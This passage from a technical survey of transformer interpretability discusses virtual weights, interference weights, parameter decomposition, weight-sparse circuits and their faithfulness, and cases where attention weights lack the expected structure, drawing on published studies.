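| Through a head, at full attention | rᵀ W_O W_V d |
| From the feature to the output scores | U d |
| Attention score between query feature d and key feature d′ | dᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d′ |

Learning the features takes a lot of text. Once they exist, computing the virtual weights takes none.

### Explaining a single attention score

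Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the last row of this table to explain why a head attended where it did. They write the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features, each with a constant b and an error e for whatever the autoencoder missed. Multiplying out the score gives

score = Σ a_i a′_j (d_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_j) + terms containing b or e

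where the sum runs over all pairs of a query feature i and a key feature j. Each term is a query-key attribution, a virtual weight multiplied by the strengths of two features on this input. If the virtual weight is 0.2 and the strengths are 5 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Earlier tracing had shown only that it copied the name from the first "Sally". The attributions showed that the copying heads attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in the keys of the relevant heads (3 to 10% of all heads), the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

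In another prompt, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. They found two sets of heads that compare the words directly, though they had expected the model to recall the banana's color and compare it with the color in the question. In one set, pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score and pairing red with banana lowers it, while the other set does the reverse. Replacing yellow with red on the query side of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no. This division was partly visible without features or text, because the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K tended to be positive in the first set and negative in the second.

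An attribution explains why one position scored high, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find out why the others scored lower. The error terms can also hide a step. On a multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the right option because of "correct answer" features, but the error terms obscured where those features came from.

The attributions also describe only one input at a time. The virtual weights are the same for every input, so a table of them might describe the whole model if its large entries were the ones that mattered.

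### Three features in two dimensions

A language model appears to use far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Take three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart:

```
d1 = ( 1,    0     )
d2 = (-0.5,  0.866 )
d3 = (-0.5, -0.866 )
```

Let the task be to pass on features 1 and 2 unchanged and to triple feature 3. The outputs read along d1, d2 and 3 × d3, and a final step sets negative results to zero, as many feed-forward layers do. The virtual weights are:

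| Output | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

The task needs only the diagonal. The other entries are interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful and exist because the connections share too few dimensions. No choice of directions could make them all zero while keeping the three diagonal entries nonzero, because the resulting table would have rank 3, and a table that passes through two dimensions has rank at most 2.

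The weight from feature 1 that is largest in magnitude is the −1.5 to output 3. When feature 1 occurs alone, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −1.5, and the final step turns them into the correct answer, 1, 0 and 0. Deleting the −1.5 would not change that answer. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the sums are 0.5, −1 and 1.5, so outputs 1 and 3 are half what they should be, and the −1.5 causes the error in output 3. How much error it causes overall depends on how often the two features occur together, which the table doesn't show.

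In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) compared two small models of this kind, trained from different random seeds, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The weights the task needed were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, needed weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

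They also discuss two ways to define interference. One is to compare each weight with the weight an uncompressed model would have. The other is to remove the weight and check whether the loss rises. Only the second classifies each weight by what it does in the trained model.

### A language model with every virtual weight written out

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a real but very small language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained the model on English text and code. It has one layer, four heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization or biases, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices. A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the feed-forward layer, and a correction term makes up for the transcoder's errors.

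Writing out every connection between the 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 outputs gives about 331 million virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens and positions to outputs, directly | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, directly | 21 million |
| Features to outputs | 17 million |
| Tokens and positions to outputs, through the four heads | 84 million |
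| Tokens and positions to features, through the four heads | 84 million |
| Attention scores of the four heads | 105 million |

The fourth and last rows are the value-output and query-key score matrices from the first section, with positions included.

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

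effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists what the weight adds to each output score, p is the model's predicted probabilities, Var_p is the variance under those probabilities, and E is the average over a body of text. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to output j, it becomes

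effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activity of the source. Suppose the source is fully active, with s = 1. A weight of 4 to an output with probability 0.0001 then has an effectiveness of 0.0008, while a weight of 1 to an output with probability 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105. The smaller weight is about 130 times as effective, because other parts of the model have practically ruled out the larger weight's target.

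Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. If t is the correct next token, then for a weight directly to output j

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j = t, otherwise 0)]

A positive value means the weight helps. If token j is never correct when the source is active, a positive weight can only do harm, because the second term is always zero and the first is negative.

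### From "IN" to "utions"

The model was trained on text that includes some academic titles in capitals, and it can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so that weight is harmful. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths outweigh it.

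Among the direct weights from "IN", the one to "T" is the most effective, followed by the one to "E". The other top entries are also plausible continuations in capitals. Turner and colleagues found that the helpfulness of these weights is only weakly related to their size, but much more clearly related to their effectiveness. Size also varies far less than effectiveness. The median size is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the highest.

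This example is persuasive because it involves no learned features. Tokens and outputs have known meanings, so an imperfect transcoder can't be to blame.

For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights are the right ones. They point to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and the strongest negative weights suppress European word pieces such as " European" and " fran". Sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. A feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages falls between these two cases. Its largest weights are to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones near the top.

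### A large input that another path cancels

One feature fires strongly on newlines in computer code, especially in blocks of repeated declarations. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the sequence, which suggests it detects certain places in the text. The newline token's weight is small and ranks far below these.

The position weights are misleading because position also reaches the feature through the attention heads. When Turner and colleagues plotted the two contributions against each other, one fell by almost exactly as much as the other rose (a slope of −0.993). Their sum was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needs to fire. Someone who read only the direct weights would have found a large position signal that practically disappears when the model runs. This cancellation is only approximate and depends on where the heads attend,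 unlike the exchange of constants between paths in the second section.

Attention and inhibition together control the feature. In code, the heads bring in information from tokens such as "public" and ");", which pushes the feature toward activating on newlines and other whitespace. Strong negative direct weights from the other whitespace tokens keep it off on those tokens. Newlines have no such strong negative weights, so only they pass the threshold. Sorting by effectiveness put these negative weights at the top.

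### How many weights matter

Turner and colleagues tested this across the whole model by removing virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measuring the loss on new text. The full model's loss is 3.38, and guessing uniformly among all tokens would give 8.32.

| Weights removed | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- |
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first gave much worse predictions at every stage than removing weights in order of effectiveness. But even removing them in order of effectiveness gave poor predictions once 99% of the weights were gone, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters.

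Measuring helpfulness takes much more computation, so they estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6% helped on average and 12.7% did nothing at all. Even after they set aside weights whose effect they couldn't distinguish from zero, the helpful share was still tens of percent. About 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total benefit in the sample, and 13.6% account for 99%. But 2.4% of all 331 million weights is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These totals also assume that the effects of single weights add up, which may not be true when many are removed at once.

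Harmful weights are common, but their effects are small. The total harm in the sample was about a thirteenth of the total benefit, and within each kind of connection, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Training tends to correct weights that often damage predictions, but does little to correct those that rarely affect them.

### Size alone does not rank weights

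A researcher who sorts virtual weights by size may therefore find a real circuit, as with the Chinese feature, or a connection that never helps, as with "IN". The researcher can't tell which from the weights alone, and needs at least some data to see which units are active together and which outputs are plausible at the time.

This doesn't undermine the clean tables from disentangled transformers and small path-finding graphs, because those models had enough dimensions to keep the connections separate. Interference is more likely to affect word lists from language model heads, because tens of thousands of tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. Any word at the top of such a list, strange or sensible, could be there because of interference.

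Score tables have the same problem. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) learned separate query and key features for three layers of GPT-2 small and computed a virtual weight for every query-key pair in every head, about 69 million per layer. It gives two reasons not to rely on the largest entries. First, the table treats all features as equally strong, though some are typically much stronger than others when active, which is also why small singular values can matter. Second, two features that never occur together can have a large entry, since the model may save space by placing them close together without hurting its performance.

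The project therefore trained a mask to delete every entry that wasn't needed to reproduce the attention patterns. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the entries, and the 25,000 to 51,000 left in each layer still reproduced the patterns closely. That percentage overstates how selective the mask was, because 80 to 95% of the learned features never became active, so removing their entries had no effect on the patterns. Among the active features, the mask removed 80 to 90% of the entries.

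### Weighting by co-activation

The easiest remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active its source is when its target is active. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a version that counts cases more heavily when the target is strongly active. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights join features that were never active together in millions of tokens, and the adjustment reduces those weights to zero.

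Turner and colleagues found that such scores rank weights much as effectiveness does. Effectiveness doesn't scale well to the largest models, so these scores, which take less computation, are the practical choice there. But they share the main weakness of effectiveness, which is that they measure how much a weight does rather than whether it helps. They also describe the model only on the text used to compute them, and unusual input could activate a connection that ordinary text never does. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

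Better scores probably won't produce a short description of the model either. If tens of percent of the virtual weights help, even a perfect ranking would leave tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues conclude that tokens and transcoder features may be the wrong basis, and that the same model could have far fewer important weights in a different basis.

### Decomposing the parameters

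Bushnaq and colleagues look for that basis in the parameters themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which every piece reads along one direction v and writes along one direction u. Unlike singular vectors, these directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same when the unneeded pieces are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, including combinations that an adversary chooses to do the most damage.

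For a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, this produced about 10,000 active pieces, and each position needed an average of 205 of them. In the second layer's attention, the query matrix had only 15 active pieces and the key matrix had 48. The layer's attention scores are sums over pairs of one query piece and one key piece, so a researcher can consider 720 pairs instead of a table of all tokens.

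One pair of query and key pieces accounts for most of the attention to recent tokens. Both pieces are needed at over 96% of positions, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing any other query piece had little effect. The head with the strongest version holds only part of the mechanism, although researchers had usually attributed this behavior to a single "previous token head". The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, and the heads differ in how far back they attend to these tokens.

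A more selective query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts, mostly in two heads, with one key piece for "it" and another mainly for "there". Together, these pieces detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", but only crudely, because a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The query piece also responds to the verb in "she is", but removing it there usually makes no difference because neither key piece is active. Even in this basis, a strong response doesn't guarantee an effect.

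Other work supports the finding that attention behaviors extend across heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders for attention layers in which each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features also looked less coherent.

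The decomposition still needs data. Bushnaq and colleagues can compute from the weights how strongly two pieces interact, but they have to run the model to learn whether a piece is typically active in a positive or a negative direction. Turner and colleagues point out that virtual weights between such pieces pass through the same narrow residual stream and will interfere as well.

The decomposition also isn't fully faithful to the model. With only the needed pieces switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training. An adversary given 20 steps to choose which pieces to remove did moderate damage, but one given 160 steps changed the predictions completely. Bushnaq and colleagues note that complete robustness may be an unrealistic goal, because an adversary can also exploit random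 interference among unused pieces.

### Training with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead set all but the largest entries of every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. This sparsity also gives individual entries of W_Q and W_K a meaning that they lack in ordinary models, because applying the arbitrary matrix A from the second section would mix the coordinates and generally fill in the zeros.

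They trained these models on Python code and then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit that decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark has two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
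2. A later head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The last token's query is constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

The head needs only one coordinate of its queries and keys and one of its values. The two neurons and these two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so a researcher might have found the circuit by following the weights. Other circuits are much harder to trace. One that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 connections, plus a group of less important parts with another 1,217. Because this circuit averages a bracket signal over the whole context, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would fail on very long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

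In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights without choosing a task first. A language model wrote a short rule for when each weight matters. They then removed the weight except where the rule applied, and checked on new text whether keeping it there restored most of the performance lost by removing it everywhere.

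| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so sparsity probably explains the gap between them. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. The test covered only feed-forward layers, so it provides no direct evidence about attention weights.

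Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to ever match the most capable models. The group has begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two. In one test, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model also changed which mark the ordinary model predicted.

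### Small circuits can be unfaithful

Drori repeated the sparse training on simple stories and also found small, readable circuits. But in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori shows that the search for the smallest circuit can find mechanisms that the full model doesn't use.

One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The extracted circuit had no query or key weights, so its attention was uniform. It still worked because the value weights it kept respond almost only to names. Someone who read this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to look for the name, although the full model uses its query and key weights to find it.

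Drori also searched for a circuit that predicts "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, which the model had no reason to learn. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, while the real task needed around 10 units for a similar loss. In another task, the search often found circuits that gave the wrong pronoun whenever two people in a sentence had the same gender, although the full model is right in 81% of such cases.

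Bushnaq and colleagues found the same problem in their own model. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", a circuit of six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. When an adversary could switch some of the discarded pieces back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. For a circuit of 150 pieces that they had selected using such an adversary, the probability fell only to 0.443.

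Drori blames the search procedure rather than sparse training. Drori's version set discarded units to zero, while Gao and colleagues had set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had also checked that removing their circuits from the full models severely impaired performance on the tasks. That shows the models need those units, but not that the units play the same role in the circuit as in the full model. Drori found several whose role changed, including one that responded to female names in the circuit and to male names in the full model.

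## Models that do the task without the expected weights

Sometimes a model does a task well, but the task's structure doesn't appear in the matrix where it's expected. In the models below, the query-key and value-output products differ from the prediction for several unrelated reasons. The exact symmetries of a head's four matrices can't explain these differences, because they leave both products unchanged.

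### Matching brackets without a stack

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied Dyck languages, in which every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type, in the right order. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. Programs usually parse these sequences with a stack, putting each opening bracket on top and removing it when its partner arrives. The next closing bracket must therefore match the one on top. One would expect a head that attends to this last unmatched opening bracket, and an earlier study had reported such heads.

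A two-layer transformer can manage without one. Suppose the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth (how deeply it is nested), and the second layer's head attends equally to everything. Let the value matrix give each type of opening bracket at each depth its own direction, and give the closing partner the opposite direction. For the sequence "( [", the head adds up these vectors:

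| Token | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| ( at depth 1 | r₁ |
| [ at depth 2 | s₂ |
| ( at depth 3 | r₃ |
| ) closing depth 3 | −r₃ |

The last two cancel, leaving r₁ + s₂. A feed-forward network can pick out the deepest bracket in this sum, the square one, so the next closing bracket must be "]". The sum serves as the stack, even though the score matrix is constant.

Wen and colleagues prove that a model with uniform attention can generate bracket sequences of any length if a start marker comes first. The models they trained with attention held uniform were more than 99% accurate.

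Uniform attention is only one of infinitely many solutions. In their model, layer normalization follows the head, so only the direction of the head's output matters and we can ignore the softmax's division by the total. A token with score s and value vector v then adds exp(s) v. A closed pair of brackets has no bearing on what comes next, so its two contributions should cancel for every query:

exp(s_open) v_open + exp(s_close) v_close = 0

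In a model that predicts perfectly at every length, the contributions of a closed bracket pair must add up to zero. If they added up to a nonzero vector u, inserting the same pair β times into a sequence would make the head's total w + βu, where w comes from the other tokens. As β grows, normalization would leave only the direction of u, and the model would lose track of which bracket is still open.

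This requires the two value vectors to point in opposite directions, and the difference between the two scores to equal the logarithm of the ratio of the vectors' lengths. Those lengths don't depend on the query, so the difference can't either. For any two closing brackets q₁ and q₂ as queries,

(q₁ − q₂)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (k_open − k_close) = 0

where k_open and k_close are the first layer's outputs for the pair. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It is also sufficient, given a suitable value matrix and feed-forward network.

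The condition does not restrict the scores for opening brackets. For example, with two queries and one kind of bracket pair, the scores, written as (opening, closing), can be (0, 0) for both queries. They can also be (3, 2) for one query and (−5, −6) for the other, as long as the closing bracket's value vector is about 2.7 times as long as the opening bracket's.

The task therefore constrains the weights by tying the scores to the lengths of the value vectors. A researcher who knows this condition can test for it, but would not find it by comparing the score matrix with a stack. Wen and colleagues measured how far trained models departed from balance. Models that departed further did worse on sequences about 16 times as long as the training ones, and a training penalty that reduced the imbalance improved accuracy on those longer sequences.

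### Forty random starts

The theorem describes which solutions exist but not which ones training finds. Wen and colleagues therefore trained two-layer, one-head models on sequences with two bracket types, at most four levels of nesting and fewer than 28 brackets. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but their second-layer attention rarely resembled a stack. It also changed with the learning rate, the position encoding and the random initialization.

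To measure the variation, they compared models from 40 random starts on one sequence of 16 brackets, summing the squared differences between attention weights.

| Patterns compared | Average difference |
| --- | --- |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |
| Trained models without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Trained models with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Trained models whose first layer gives only type and depth | 0.24 |

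The two middle rows are close to the random baseline, but this measure can exaggerate disagreement. If two heads put all their attention on different tokens in one row of the attention matrix, that row alone adds 2 to the total, so two models with a total of 2.2 could agree almost everywhere else.

The last row is more surprising because training produced nearly the same pattern each time, even though the theorem allows infinitely many in exactly this setting. Much of the variation in the ordinary models may therefore come from their first layers. Other encodings of type and depth led to other patterns, so the agreement holds only for a given encoding.

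Training several seeds would reveal this kind of freedom, because equally accurate models would match the template to very different degrees.

Attention can also look meaningful without contributing anything. When Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy its input, its head attended only to closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying. The residual stream can carry each token to the output without the head.

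### One matrix at a time

Wen and colleagues argue more broadly that methods that examine one component at a time, which they call myopic, can't establish what a transformer does. Their main theorem on this point concerns any transformer with L layers and a random transformer with 4L layers and wider matrices. With high probability, setting some of the random weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged can produce a close approximation of the original transformer. Half of the layers compute this approximation, and the other half, which can be at any depth, pass their input on almost unchanged.

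For any matrix in the large network, two pruned versions can have identical copies of it and still compute entirely different functions, because the matrix can belong to a layer that is idle in both. Inspecting that matrix therefore can't distinguish the two functions.

The argument shows that examining one matrix alone is not enough. Two networks that compute different functions must differ somewhere, so a reader who examines all the matrices will find the difference. The theorem also concerns pruned random networks, which trained networks may not resemble. Wen and colleagues accept that their results don't contradict work that explains the whole circuit of a particular model. Their own balance condition is a joint analysis, since it depends on the scores, the value vectors and the normalization together.

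I think the objection is strongest against negative conclusions. Finding no stack in a model's score matrix doesn't show that the model has failed to learn nesting. To show that, a researcher would also have to rule out the possibility that the value vectors and the layers that read them handle it.

### The identity in another block

The structure may also be in the right matrix but the wrong block. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer disentangled transformer to restore a shuffled list to its original order, given the shuffled list and the permutation that had produced it. The first 10 input positions held the rows of the permutation matrix, and the next 10 held the shuffled items.

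The task is impossible at any depth with the usual causal mask, because at least one item has to move to an earlier position and the mask blocks that. The trained model's error was about 2.5 with the mask, the same as guessing, and 0.00015 without it.

Alur and colleagues had already constructed a solution by hand that first pairs each shuffled item with the row of the permutation matrix that specifies where it belongs. The trained model forms the same pairs but moves the other half of each pair.

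| | Built by hand | Found by training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the first layer copies | Permutation rows, to the items | Items, to the permutation rows |
| Queries in the identity block | Positions 11 to 20 | Positions 1 to 10 |
| Keys in the identity block | Positions 1 to 10 | Positions 11 to 20 |
| Where the answer comes from | The items in their own places | The copied items |

The first-layer matrix has nine 10 × 10 blocks, and in each solution only one is large. The trained model has its identity matrix in the block that mirrors the one the hand construction uses, so someone who scored only the predicted block would find no match in a nearly perfect model.

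Plotting the whole matrix reveals the mistake immediately. Scoring all nine blocks would too, as long as the null comparison also uses the best of nine scores. The task doesn't favor either solution. Alur and colleagues show the weights of only one trained model, so we can't tell from them how often training produces each solution.

### Structure in the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left every head and feed-forward layer at its random starting values and trained only the token and position embeddings and the output matrix U. Each model had two layers. The accuracies are medians over 10 random starts.

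| Task | Frozen, 1,024 dimensions | Frozen, 16 dimensions | Fully trained, 1,024 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two numbers modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Recalling the value paired with a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Adding 10-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

The proposed explanation is that a wide random network already computes many functions, each on a small set of directions, and that training the embeddings steers the inputs into directions where the network happens to do the task. On the recall task, the heads' attention patterns resembled those of an induction head. For modular addition, the embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained models.

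Frozen models work less well when a task needs many directions or a lot of storage. They memorized 4.5% of a list of arbitrary associations, compared with 80.5% for trained models. On TinyStories, a frozen model with 512 dimensions did about as well as a fully trained one with 32.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that inspecting parameter matrices directly may be a fundamentally limited way to characterize what a model has learned. This is clearly true of the d × d product W_QᵀW_K, which in these models is pure noise. But the table of tokens, EᵀW_QᵀW_K E, also contains the trained embeddings. Here is a small example with a frozen product, two query tokens and two key tokens:

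```
W_Q^T W_K = [ 1  2 ]     query embeddings: (-1, 2) and (1, -1)
            [ 1  1 ]     key embeddings:   ( 1, 0) and (0,  1)

scores    = [ 1  0 ]
            [ 0  1 ]
```

Each query picks out its own key, although nothing in the frozen product indicates this. If we keep the embeddings and replace the product with another arbitrary matrix, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the scores become (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each query picks out the wrong key.

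This creates a problem for the null comparison that keeps the trained embeddings and draws a new random head. Although the original head was never trained, it would easily beat the new one because the embeddings fit the original. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* also combined trained embeddings with new random layers, and it points out that the embeddings had not been trained to suit those layers.

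A better check is to restore the head's own starting weights, keep everything else as trained, and recompute the table. If the untrained head scores as well as the trained one, the structure came from the embeddings. This requires a checkpoint from before training, which many published models lack.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze W_Q and W_K and trained everything else. They also built a model whose attention patterns are random and never depend on the input.

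| Task | Standard | Frozen W_Q and W_K | Fixed random attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieving a paired value (accuracy) | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of earlier occurrences (accuracy) | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text (log perplexity) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The frozen model still formed an induction head, so what it learned about where to attend must be in the weights that produce the input to the queries and keys: the embeddings and, for later layers, the earlier value matrices and feed-forward layers. A second-layer table that leaves these weights out would show only noise.

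Dong and colleagues describe the frozen model as competitive at language modeling, but the differences in log perplexity mean its perplexity is about a third higher than the standard model's on Wikipedia text and 12% higher on web text. Learned queries and keys therefore do contribute something there. They weren't needed for adding 10-digit numbers or judging Yelp reviews, where fixed random attention reached 100% and 92.6%, compared with 98.6% and 90.6% for the standard model.

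### Attention that ignores the input

A model with trainable queries and keys can also end up with attention that doesn't depend on the input. Rende and Viteritti (2024), in *Are queries and keys always relevant?*, found this for the J₁-J₂ Heisenberg model, which describes a grid of quantum spins that interact with their nearest and next-nearest neighbors. The transformer receives an arrangement of spins, divided into 2 × 2 patches, and outputs the corresponding value of the wave function. It is trained to find the lowest-energy state. No candidate state can have an energy below the true minimum, so a lower result is always better.

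They compared two kinds of attention that use both content and position with a third that uses only the relative position of the patches. For a 10 × 10 grid, the results were:

| Attention | Energy | Parameters | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content and position in one softmax | −0.497025 | 184,900 | 28 hours |
| Softmax of content, plus a position term | −0.497108 | 184,900 | 28 hours |
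| Position only | −0.497184 | 155,620 | 12.5 hours |

All three energies are within 0.14% of the best reference estimate, and the simplest model's is the closest. On a 6 × 6 grid, the three energies are again almost equal.

Rende and Viteritti then examined one-layer models that had queries and keys. The attention patterns differed from input to input before training but were practically identical afterward. In the version with a separate position term, the average content term had become a constant plus some extra weight on each patch itself, both of which the position term could have supplied.

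This could mislead someone reading the weights. If W_QᵀW_K were zero, the softmax would be uniform, with no extra weight on a patch's own position. The product must therefore be nonzero, and a researcher might interpret it as a rule for matching patches by content. But running the model on a few different inputs would show that the attention hardly changes. The researcher could also replace each head's attention with its average over many inputs and see whether the energy gets worse.

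Rende and Viteritti explain the result through correlations. Attention connects correlated parts of the input, and in these systems distant parts are nearly independent whatever the spins are. Attention between distant parts should therefore be close to zero for every input, which they argue requires queries and keys to vanish in large systems. This argument seems too strong for the single-softmax version, where a very negative position term could also suppress attention between distant parts. Rende and Viteritti also warn that their argument may matter little for inputs of ordinary length, and that correlations in literary texts can extend over very long distances.

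### How fast queries and keys learn

A model may reach a low loss before its query-key weights have grown much, even when attending to particular tokens would help. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) analyzes this in a one-layer model. Each training sequence mixes relevant tokens, which indicate the correct answer, with irrelevant ones.

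Under their assumptions, the value-output and query-key matrices each grow from zero along a fixed pattern, so only the sizes of the two patterns change. Call the sizes v and q, let α be the share of attention on relevant tokens, and let r be the query-key learning rate divided by the value-output learning rate. Dividing one of their growth equations by the other gives

dq/dv = r c (1 − α) v

where c is a constant that depends on the data. While α is well below 1, q therefore grows roughly as r times the square of v. Over time, v grows like the logarithm of the number of steps and q like the logarithm squared.

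The loss depends on the product αv. The model can reduce it by attending more to the relevant tokens or by making their value columns larger. Once the loss is near zero, both patterns practically stop growing, and r determines how much each has contributed by then. Solving the equations for one of their simulated settings, with five relevant tokens, 50 irrelevant ones and five possible answers, gives these values when the loss reaches 0.001:

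| r | v | q | Attention on relevant tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 68 | 0.33 | 12% |
| 1 | 19 | 2.1 | 44% |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 98% |

Uniform attention would put 9% on the relevant tokens, so the first model barely selects them, yet it predicts as well as the third.

The query-key patterns in the three models differ only in size, so the average gap distinguishes them but the cosine doesn't. In a real model, other weights could easily obscure a pattern as weak as the first model's.

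Fusing matrices has a similar effect to changing the learning rates. With equal rates, models with a fused value-output matrix attended sharply to the relevant tokens, while models with all four matrices separate, as in ordinary transformers, often predicted correctly with little attention on those tokens. This happens because gradients for separate matrices scale with the matrices themselves, so the value-output product learns faster as it grows. This is another reason to be cautious about disentangled transformers, which use fused matrices. An ordinary model may reach the same loss with a fainter version of the predicted block.

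Vashisht and Ramaswamy also trained models on real datasets in which people had marked the relevant words. They multiplied the query-key learning rate by 20 to 100, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset | Test score, normal | Test score, faster | Examples with concentrated attention, normal | Examples with concentrated attention, faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (questions about a text) | 56.1 | 56.9 | 12.7% | 43.0% |
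| Subject-verb agreement | 92.4 | 93.4 | 41.7% | 76.9% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 55.7 | 56.9 | 0% | 43.5% |

Attention is concentrated when a large share of it falls on the marked words. On SQuAD, the average attention on those words rose only from 0.06 to 0.10, so the improvement is smaller than the percentages suggest. These measurements describe attention patterns, and the weight matrices may not have changed to the same degree.

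A reader who finds a faint query-key pattern can retrain the model with a higher query-key learning rate. If the pattern becomes clear and accuracy stays the same, the task didn't require a strong pattern.

### The same behavior in another layer

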